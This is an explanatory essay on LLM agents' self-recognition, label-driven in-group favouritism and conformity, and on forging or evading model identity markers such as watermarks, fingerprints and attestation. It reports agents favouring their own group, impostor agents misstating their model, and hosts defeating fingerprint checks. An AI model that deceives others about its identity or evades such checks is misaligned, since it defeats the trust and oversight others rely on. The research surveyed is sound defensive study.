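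Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The classifier distinguished news summaries by Llama-3.1-8B from human ones about 99% of the time when given one of each, even without the article. Because the comparison was with human text, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize AI writing in general, which wouldn't help an agent distinguish its own model from others.

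### Why an internal signal may not produce a usable report

A trained classifier can find a pattern that the model itself never uses when it answers a question. To output "I wrote this", the model would have to turn the pattern into words, and its training may never have rewarded that.

G. and Lindsey found that a model can be made to misreport whether it wrote the opening words of its own answer. They asked Llama-3.1-70B a question, then asked whether someone else had supplied the opening of its answer. It was often right. They then replaced the model's stored record of the question with the record of a related question. When the new record didn't match the answer, the model wrongly reported that someone had supplied the opening. When the new record matched an opening that the researchers had supplied, the model stopped reporting it.

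The part of this change that involved surprise and entropy did not affect the model's report. The model apparently compared its answer with what it had been about to say, whereas its entropy depends partly on how predictable the text is. An agent reading someone else's message cannot make this comparison because it did not plan the message, even if the sender is an exact copy.

Low entropy would be an imperfect marker in any case, because text that a model has memorized also lowers it. G. and Lindsey also found that Llama's entropy was higher when it read text it had written in a different character, such as a pirate. A copy with different instructions may therefore seem less familiar than a copy with the same ones.

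All these studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current models may be better at recognizing themselves. For most agents, though, this ability hardly matters, because a message header or a prompt can include the model's name.

### Being told that the opponent is oneself

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models play when falsely told that they are playing themselves. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for games of 20 rounds. In some games they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent", and in others they gave the model's own name as its opponent's.

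In each round, each of two models received 10 points and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the models split it equally. A model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, so it earned more in any single round by keeping everything. But if both contributed everything, each got 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

Long and Teplica also told the models to prioritize the common good, told them to prioritize their own payoff, or gave them neither instruction. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it saw its own name, in games where both players had the same kind of instruction.

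| Model | Common good, first study | Neutral, first study | Own payoff, first study | Common good, second study | Neutral, second study | Own payoff, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

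In the first study, the name made models with the selfish instruction contribute more. This could be sensible, because a player that expects its opponent to make the same choice can expect 16 points if it contributes and 10 if it doesn't. The same reasoning doesn't explain why models told to care about the common good contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of defection.

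Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, in which Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each choice. The repetition may have contributed to the effect, since Sonnet 4's output in one game of the first study mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder" and described it as a sign of increasing emphasis on competition.

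Long and Teplica then had four real copies of a model play together. When told to prioritize the common good, copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if they saw their own name, whereas in the two-player studies the name had slightly reduced their contributions. The players were all copies whether or not they saw the name, so the difference shows the effect of the name rather than of sharing a model.

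### Labels that split a group

A name can also affect how agents coordinate. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents, from up to five model families, that tried to reach a common decision in two games. In one, they had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote out members, each by a majority of about two thirds, until only a few were left. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

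Agents gained nothing from supporting their own family. Del Giudice and colleagues varied only the labels that agents saw, then looked for clusters of agents whose votes followed one another's. The table shows how closely these clusters matched the labels or the true families, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
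|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | Those names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | The false names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Agents grouped themselves by label even when the label was false. They also formed clusters when the labels were colours instead of model family names, so the reputation of particular models can't be the whole explanation.

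In the study in the first row, Del Giudice and colleagues also found that a model assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from its own family, with or without labels. Agents without labels could therefore have used a trace of family style to recognize each other, but they didn't cluster by family.

On average, labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81% and made them take 30% more rounds to decide. When agents used the same voting system to answer difficult science questions, labelled groups were also about a tenth less likely to get the right answer.

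Agents that followed their own family's choice made it harder for the whole group to agree, because a decision needed votes from most of the group. In a group of nine with three agents from each family, no family had enough votes alone. Markers helped people coordinate in the experiment with circles and triangles, but there a player needed to match only one partner and could ask for one with the same shape.

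### Trusting a wrong answer

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a group label makes an agent believe its peers. They showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The table shows how often a model gave up its own answer for theirs, which happened 13.3% of the time without group labels.

| How the groups differed | Peers from own group | Peers from the other group |
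|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

For model families, the rise from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant, but the fall to 6.9% was. The rise became significant when Soffer and colleagues excluded one small Llama model that was far more easily swayed than the rest. The other family was always GPT, so the fall could partly reflect how the models respond to GPT in particular.

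When an eighth peer from the other group gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these differences. They then conformed 6.7% of the time without labels, 8.1% with peers from their own group and 5.6% with peers from the other group.

An agent that trusts copies of its own model more than other agents is following a questionable policy, even when no agent is lying, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among seven copies is therefore usually weaker evidence than agreement among seven different models.

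### When giving has a cost

Agents in the voting and conformity experiments did not have to give anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much this matters. Eight agents, all running on the same model, were put into two teams with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. In one version the agents, like Tajfel's schoolboys, could not keep any points for themselves, and in the other they could.

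Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested showed a large label effect in the first version. Knowing only the team names, they gave their own team a median of about 6 points more than the other. When they could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. Changes to the prompt for GPT-4.1 mini suggest that the prompt's wording contributed. With the original prompt, which included a sentence saying that agents would receive nothing either way, agents gave all ten points to one side in more than half of their decisions. Removing that sentence reduced the share to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

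Each point given was worth one point to the recipient, so giving did not increase the total. This makes the experiment a better test of favouritism than of cooperation.

Their teams' past behaviour affected agents' favouritism more than the names did. After ten rounds of play, the gap in favour of their own team grew by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models, and it extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly disappeared if everyone in the invented history had divided points equally, and it reversed if the agent's own team had favoured the other. The agents were mostly copying what they had seen, as people do when they learn a group's norms.

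The agents also kept track of individuals. The 11 stronger models gave more to an outsider who had been generous than to a teammate who had been stingy. In a later test, most of these models gave about nine points to an established teammate and about one to a newcomer with the same label. A false beard that had just joined would therefore get little if an established member was also asking, though it might still get more than a stranger from the other team.

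The size of these effects depended on how Chen worded the task. For example, rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly, whether or not they could keep some. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But some GPT-5.6 models showed the strongest favouritism of all, and the even splits depended on circumstances, so these results don't show that favouritism has disappeared in newer models.

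### Does the same model mean the same conduct?

A model's name can help predict how often it will cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two figures aren't fully comparable, because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. But even after its opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Opus 4.6, so much of the gap must come from the models rather than their opponents.

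The maker's name predicts cooperation less reliably. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An agent that trusted a model family because its earlier versions cooperated could be badly wrong about the next version.

Sharing a model does not by itself make agents cooperate. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano would almost never cooperate, whether or not they recognized each other. Comparing how often models cooperate with copies of themselves (self-play) and with other models (cross-play) might show whether they favour their own kind. Affonso had 16 models play themselves and one another, but a higher cooperation rate in self-play could have a simple explanation other than favouritism.

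Suppose that one model plays tit-for-tat and another always defects, in games of ten rounds:

| Pair | Rounds in which the first player cooperates | Rounds in which the second player cooperates | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the tit-for-tat model | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Two copies of the defecting model | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | 5% |

Copies cooperate 50% of the time on average and mixed pairs only 5%, although neither model has information about which model it is playing. Affonso's prompts described the opponent only as another player, and cooperative models cooperated less when they faced defectors. A difference between self-play and cross-play in these games would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism.

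A better test would use a one-off donation game, so the agents have no earlier moves to respond to. Researchers could separately vary whether two agents share a model, whether they are told they share one, and whether they have the same instructions.

### How prompts break the link

The same model can behave very differently under different instructions. In Long and Teplica's second study, GPT-4o kept its contributions steady or raised them when it was told to prioritize the common good or given only the rules. When told to maximize its own points, it contributed less as the game went on. Affonso planned to vary the models' goals and personalities through prompts but did not do so at scale, so the cooperation rates in that study describe models without such instructions.

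An agent's experience can change its conduct as much as an instruction can. The table shows how the three even-handed models behaved after Chen gave them an invented history. The figures are the points the models gave their own team minus the points they gave the other team, when they could also keep some for themselves.

| Model | Each team had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own team had favoured the other |
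|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Astra had seemed impartial in the main test because its copies all began by splitting evenly and so saw only even splits. Two copies that join different groups could end up treating outsiders in opposite ways. Opus 5.5's behaviour was harder to change, especially towards favouring its own team, so some models are more predictable than others.

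A prompt can stop an agent from helping others without changing which model it runs, much as a mutation can switch off the helping caused by a green-beard gene but leave the beard. Such mutations are rare, whereas an operator can write "accept help but never give any" whenever it is advantageous. Suppose a model normally cooperates 70% of the time, but only 5% of the time with this instruction. If a third of operators use it, an agent that knows only the name of its partner's model should expect the partner to cooperate about 48% of the time.

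Joining the deer hunt described earlier is still worthwhile at 48%, since the threshold is one in three. Operators would also gain nothing in that game by writing such an instruction. In a donation game, however, every operator gains by writing it, so the share that do should grow.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Similar agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma even if each wants only its own payoff. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two players each choose a policy to act for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision. A trusted mediator might provide this number, or the agents might be able to see that they were built from the same code.

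Suppose each policy cooperates if a number is no higher than that policy's threshold. The number is the difference between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the number is at most 1, so both always cooperate.

A player who wants to cheat would have to lower their threshold, but this makes the policies less similar. The table shows the result in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 when the other player keeps a threshold of 1. (The original example adds one point to every payoff, which makes no difference to the players' choices.)

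| Cheat's threshold | Cheat cooperates | Other player cooperates | Cheat's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A player that cheats by lowering its threshold by 0.1 gains 0.2 from cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because the other player also cooperates less often, so it ends up worse off. With this kind of error, full cooperation is stable as long as b is at least twice c. Mutual defection is also stable, so the players won't necessarily end up cooperating.

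Learning to do so was difficult. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, with each network repeatedly adjusting to the other. In 26 runs without preparation, the networks ended at or near mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

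*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* distinguishes this mechanism from tags, which a player can keep while switching to defection. In the example above, switching to defection changes the number that the other player's policy receives as input.

Similarity-based cooperation and a true green beard both tie the marker to the behaviour, but a green-beard gene spreads by helping other carriers even if they never return the help. Suppose that one individual can keep one unit of food or give three to a second individual, who has no choice to make. If both carry the gene, the gene spreads further when the first gives the food away. Under similarity-based cooperation, the first would keep the food, because the second cannot cooperate in return.

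Two agents that share a model but serve different people are in a similar position to these players if each works only for its own side. The model's name would then be only a tag, because it stays the same when an operator rewrites the prompt. A measure of similarity could support cooperation only if it covered the prompt and anything else that affects the decision. Instructing one agent to refuse help would then make the two look less alike.

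## Can the identity markers of AI agents be forged?

An agent may also lie about which model it runs. Suppose two AI agents working for different companies have never met. The lender has a spare hour of computing time today. The borrower needs an hour today and will have a spare one tomorrow. Whoever gives up an hour loses 1, and whoever receives it gains 3. If the borrower returns the favour with probability q, the lender gains 3q − 1 on average, so lending is worthwhile only if q is above one third. But the borrower is better off by 1 if it keeps tomorrow's hour, because the two will never deal again.

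The borrower says it runs a model with a good record of cooperating. In the earlier example, agents that really ran such a model cooperated 48% of the time, because a third of their operators had told them to refuse. If impostors never return the favour, lending is worthwhile only if more than 69% of the borrowers that make this claim are telling the truth.

The borrower could offer four kinds of marker:

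| Marker | What a valid one proves | Who can check it | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | That the agent stated it | Nobody, from the name alone | Nothing |
| Watermark | A particular model probably wrote most of a text | Anyone with the secret key or access to a detector | Samples of the model's text, or an account with the real model |
| Fingerprint | An agent's answers resemble those of a particular model | Anyone who can question it and knows what answers to expect | A cheaper model trained to imitate the answers, or access to the real model |
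| Attestation | A particular program ran on protected hardware and produced a response | Anyone who knows what the program should be and trusts the hardware's maker | A flaw in the hardware or the program |

### Declared names

Even an honest agent can misidentify its model, because it may not know which one it runs on. Many agents use a model rented from a provider, which could charge for a strong model and secretly run a cheaper one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that this substitution would be profitable if customers couldn't detect it.

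### How a watermark works

In the most widely studied kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding text determine which of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) are "favoured", and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose those. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them are favoured, and γ is the share that would be favoured by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average by chance.

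Suppose γ is 0.5 and 130 of the 200 tokens in a message are favoured. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Ordinary text would score this high less than once in 50,000 messages. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for detection at 4.0, so this message just passes, but it would fail with 128 favoured tokens.

Agents often send much shorter messages. When γ is 0.5, the highest possible z is the square root of T, so a message of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach 4.0 even if every token is favoured. "Agreed, I will return the hour tomorrow" is too short to carry this watermark.

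Strangers also can't easily check a watermark of this kind. Anyone with the key knows which tokens the watermark favours and can write text full of them, so the model's developer can't safely give the key to every agent. The developer could run a public detector, but forgers could then test their drafts on it until one passed.

### How often forged watermarks pass

Forgers may not need a watermark's key or access to its detector. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained small models to rewrite ordinary text so that a detector would attribute it to another model. An and colleagues trained theirs on about 10,000 watermarked texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, mostly compared ways of removing watermarks but also tested two existing forgery methods.

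| Study | What the forger had | Watermark | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 100 pairs of ordinary texts and watermarked rewrites | PF-Watermark | 62% with the best forging model |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | Six schemes, including PF-Watermark | 29–62%, depending on the scheme and forging model |
| An and colleagues | About 10,000 watermarked texts | Favoured tokens | 70% and 99% of book reports |
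| An and colleagues | The same | SynthID | Over 80% of creative writing, but 6% and 13% of book reports |
| Li and colleagues, first method | Repeated queries and the model's token probabilities | Favoured tokens | 98–100% |
| Li and colleagues, second method | Samples of watermarked text | Favoured tokens | 0–1% |

These percentages aren't fully comparable. Huang and colleagues counted a forgery only if it kept the original meaning, and without that requirement their figure would rise from 62% to 83%. When Li and colleagues also required good writing, their first method's success rate fell to 47–64%.

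The 62% success rate is far higher than the 6% an earlier method achieved against the same watermark with 10,000 training examples, but it may be unusually high by chance. In a separate comparison, the same forging model succeeded 61% of the time after training on 100 pairs, but only 21% of the time with 50 pairs and 25% with 200. Results for two other watermarks were steadier, at 43–59% across the three training set sizes. Around half is therefore a safer estimate of the method's success rate.

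A stricter detector would not necessarily help. In An and colleagues' tests on book reports, the detector accepted 75% of genuine texts from the larger of two models and 70% of the forgeries. For the smaller model, it accepted 79% of genuine texts and 99% of the forgeries, so a stricter threshold would probably exclude genuine texts before forged ones.

An and colleagues' results for SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which works by a different rule, don't support their conclusion that their method can learn any watermark. The detector accepted 6% and 13% of forged book reports, compared with 7% and 9% of reports from the same forging models before they had learned anything about the watermark.

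A provider probably couldn't stop forgers by hiding its model's token probabilities, although the results in *MarkSec* might suggest otherwise. An and colleagues tested a version of the first method that doesn't use those probabilities, and the detector accepted 94–96% of its book reports. The second method also did better in their tests than in *MarkSec*, at 10–34%, so its success evidently depends on details of the setup.

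All three studies imitated open models with at most 20 billion parameters, so they don't directly measure how well the watermarks of the largest commercial models resist forgery.

### Genuine watermarks on misleading messages

A dishonest agent can also alter a text that has a genuine watermark. If 150 of a message's 200 tokens are favoured, z is about 7.1. Replacing 60 of the 200 tokens with ordinary text would leave about 135 favoured and lower z to about 4.9, so the detector would still attribute the whole message to the model.

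*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine existing watermarks could reveal that someone had inserted harmful content. On news articles, these watermarks scored between 0.38 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's new watermark scored 0.93. When it wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered texts, it still caught only 35% of altered ones, and when it wrongly flagged 10%, it caught 82%. It works by responding differently to malicious text, so it probably wouldn't detect a change from "two hours" to "one hour" in an offer.

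It would be even easier for the borrower to pay for access to the real model and have it write the message. The watermark would then be genuine, but like a genuine Glasgow accent, it would only be evidence of origin. It would not show whether the program that decides tomorrow whether to return the hour is generous.

### Evading a fingerprint

A fingerprint identifies a model by how it answers questions. Some fingerprints are natural, such as habits of style. Developers plant others by training a model to give a particular answer to a secret question, usually so they can recognize stolen copies.

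A dishonest host may want to hide which model it runs, or to make one model pass as another. These require different attacks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that hide the model. It assumed that the host had a full copy of the model and knew how the fingerprinting method worked, but not the secret questions. Ten methods were attacked. For eight of them, every fingerprint check failed to identify the model. For the other two, 94% and 65% of checks failed.

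Many of the methods required the model to repeat a planted answer almost exactly, so a small change to the output was enough to defeat them. Models also gave planted answers with unusual confidence, which helped the host find them. Other methods used questions that looked like random characters, and the host could refuse to answer those. The attacks usually did little harm to the model's ordinary answers. In one case, every check failed while the model kept at least 95% of its normal performance.

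Evasion is useful to an agent whose model has a bad reputation, or to a host that runs a stolen model. It doesn't help the borrower, which needs the lender to recognize a model with a good reputation.

Planted fingerprints are in effect another version of Robson's secret handshake, and they are a poor marker for cooperation between strangers. The lender would need to know the secret question and its answer, and any agent that learned them could give the same answer.

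### Passing as another model

Zhang and colleagues studied the kind of forgery the borrower would need. They used a method they call GhostPrint to train small models to imitate larger ones, then tested the imitations against three auditors. The first uses questions designed to reveal a model's identity and picks the most likely of 52 models. The second classifies an answer to an ordinary question as coming from the small model or the large one. The third uses a statistical test to compare a set of ten answers with answers from the real model. The table shows how often each auditor accepted the imitation, with the figure for the real model in brackets.

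| Imitation | Identity questions | Single answer | Set of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B posing as Gemma 7B | 95% (92%) | 59% (99%) | 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as Qwen2 7B | 76% (81%) | 71% (99%) | 40% (97%) |
| Phi-3 mini posing as Phi-3 medium | 80% (91%) | 64% (77%) | 60% (97%) |
| Gemma 2B posing as Qwen2 7B | 0% (80%) | 95% (100%) | 33% (97%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B posing as Gemma 7B | 6% (97%) | 97% (99%) | 7% (87%) |

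The identity questions worked well against models from a different family but badly against smaller models from the same family, while the single-answer auditor was weak against models from a different family. That auditor chose between only two models, so passing as the target probably depended more on losing the imitator's own style than on copying the target's exactly.

Some of these figures overstate the effect of the training. Phi-3 mini passed the ten-answer test 43% of the time before this training, which raised its success rate by only 17 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also trained several versions of each imitation and reported the best result for each auditor, so the figures in a row may come from different versions.

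The researchers also built combined versions to deceive all three auditors. The Gemma version passed the individual auditors 86%, 55% and 17% of the time. If the auditors' mistakes were independent, it would pass all three about 8% of the time, compared with 91% for the real model. Using several kinds of fingerprint together is therefore much safer than relying on one, at least until forgers learn to imitate the whole set.

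Asking more questions also helps to detect imitations. With 1,000 answers, the statistical test rejected all of them. But one imitation of Phi-3 medium passed more than half the time even with 300 answers, and few agents would ask hundreds of questions before lending an hour of computing time.

A model that successfully imitates a larger one doesn't acquire its abilities. The small Gemma model that imitated its larger relative got 9% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 50% for the larger model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the imitations also copied how often the larger models cooperate. There is little reason to expect that they did, since none of the auditors checked for cooperation.

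The borrower could also avoid training by sending the lender's questions to the real model and making all other decisions itself. In a simple version, a program tried to recognize the identity questions and forwarded only those. It passed 35–70% of the time.

### How attestation works

Attestation identifies the software on a machine instead of judging its output. It relies on a protected area of a computer, called an enclave, which even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's replies had gone through a guardrail, a program that checks messages for harmful or false content. The proof has four steps:

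1. When the program starts, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. After the program produces a response, the hardware signs a document that contains this measurement and a hash of the request and response. The owner of the machine can't read or copy the signing key.
3. The program obtains a new document for every request. A lender that puts a random number in its request can therefore tell that the document isn't left over from an earlier exchange.
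4. The lender checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key. It then compares the measurement with one it has computed from the published program, and the other hash with the messages it sent and received.

Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in ten tests, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and verification about 5 milliseconds, but the guardrail and the agent ran 25–38% slower inside the enclave. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

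The freshness check depends on what the hash covers. Jin and colleagues also allow a simpler version that leaves out the request. With that version, an agent could reuse an old document whenever it repeated the same words.

### What attestation leaves open

The lender still has to trust the company that makes or runs the hardware. In this system, that meant trusting Amazon to measure programs correctly and protect the signing keys. If Amazon failed at either, a false document could look valid.

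The measurement also covers only the program that the hardware loads at the start. Jin and colleagues wanted to let developers keep their agents' instructions secret, so their system loads the agent afterwards and doesn't measure it. The agent sent its questions to GPT-5.1 over the internet. The proof showed which service the program contacted but not which model that service ran, so a provider could substitute a cheaper model undetected.

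In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a design that covers more of the agent. Each company issues its agents certificates that list the approved model and tools and include a hash of the approved instructions. With every request, an agent sends a signed report of what it is currently running, and the company that receives the request compares the report with the certificate.

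Nguyen and Husain simulated 14 kinds of attack between two companies, using five models as agents. The attacks failed 43% of the time with no checks, usually because a model happened to refuse, and 84% of the time with all the checks in place. The table shows the attacks that changed what an agent was running.

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
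| Replacing one of its tools | 81% | 100% |
| Rewriting its instructions | 27% | 100% |

These results show that the checks work when the reports are true, but the simulation didn't test whether an attacker could forge a report. One program both produced and compared the measurements, with no signed report from a separate machine. It also checked each request only once, on arrival, so a request could then pass to other agents that nobody had checked.

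The design has another problem when the two companies' interests conflict. The borrower's company decides which instructions to approve. If it approved "accept help but never give any", the borrower would pass every check. A hash proves that nobody has changed the instructions, but the lender can't use it to read them.

An attested program can also run on thousands of machines at once, all with the same measurement. If one copy keeps the hour it borrowed, the lender can't tell whether the next borrower is that copy or a different one. Nguyen and Husain give each agent its own cryptographic key, but a company could issue as many keys as it liked. Under their design, the lender could then refuse to deal with the whole company. This limits the damage from easily created identities, provided that companies are harder to create than agents.

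Finally, proof that a program ran doesn't show that it worked as intended. The safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe messages. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that others can check the measurement, which lets a dishonest developer look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

### The state of standards

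No official standard yet covers all of this. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity of AI agents, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on agent standards. In *AI Identity* (2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed the concept paper in April along with nine other standards and proposals, and found that it identified five areas for work but gave no guidance on how to build anything. Nguyen and Husain used older standards for certificates and company networks in their own design.

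Existing standards are most useful for proving which program is connecting. Of the ten, Otsuka and colleagues judged only SPIFFE (together with related work known as WIMSE) ready for use. SPIFFE gives running programs short-lived certificates, which can show that a trusted program is connecting but not what it will do next. Two widely used protocols for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, leave most questions of identity to other systems.

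The standards are weakest when one agent passes a task to another, which passes it to a third. OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another, handles a single handoff. None of the ten standards can verify a whole chain. If the borrower is working for another agent, the lender may not be able to find out who would be responsible for returning the hour.

Many companies don't yet identify their agents separately. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 22% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 46% run them on shared access keys. The lender learns even less from a shared key than from a company's name, since the key may not show which of several agents made a promise.

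### The lender's decision

The measured success rates can be used to estimate what each marker is worth to the lender. Suppose that half of the borrowers claiming to run the cooperative model are genuine and the other half are impostors that never return the hour. The first four rows of the table assume the following:

- Any agent can declare the name.
- The watermark figures come from the larger model in An and colleagues' tests on book reports.
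- The fingerprint figures come from the Gemma 2B model posing as Gemma 7B.

The last two rows assume that attestation covers the model and that nobody has broken the hardware. In the last row, the lender can also read the borrower's instructions and rejects any borrower told to refuse, so the borrowers it accepts return the favour 70% of the time.

| Marker | Genuine borrowers accepted | Impostors accepted | Chance that an accepted borrower returns the hour | Lender's average gain per loan |
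|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 100% | 100% | 24% | −0.28 |
| Watermark | 75% | 70% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Fingerprint, identity questions | 92% | 95% | 24% | −0.29 |
| Fingerprint, set of ten answers | 100% | 23% | 39% | 0.18 |
| Attested model | 100% | 0% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Attested model and readable instructions | Those not told to refuse | 0% | 70% | 1.10 |

In these conditions, a watermark or a set of identity questions is hardly more useful than a declared name. The ten-answer fingerprint makes lending worthwhile only if at least about a third of the borrowers are genuine. It would also fail if an impostor forwarded the questions to the real model.

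Attesting the model excludes impostors, but some genuine borrowers will still have operators who told them not to return the hour. If two thirds of operators gave that instruction instead of one third, genuine borrowers would return the hour only 27% of the time, and the lender would lose by lending even with perfect proof of the model's identity.

Reading the instructions would solve much of this problem, but companies often treat them as trade secrets. The borrower could instead put its spare hour under the control of a small public program that returns the favour automatically. The lender would need to attest only that program and check that it controlled the hour, whichever model the borrower ran. The program would be both the marker and the help, like the sticky protein of the social amoeba.
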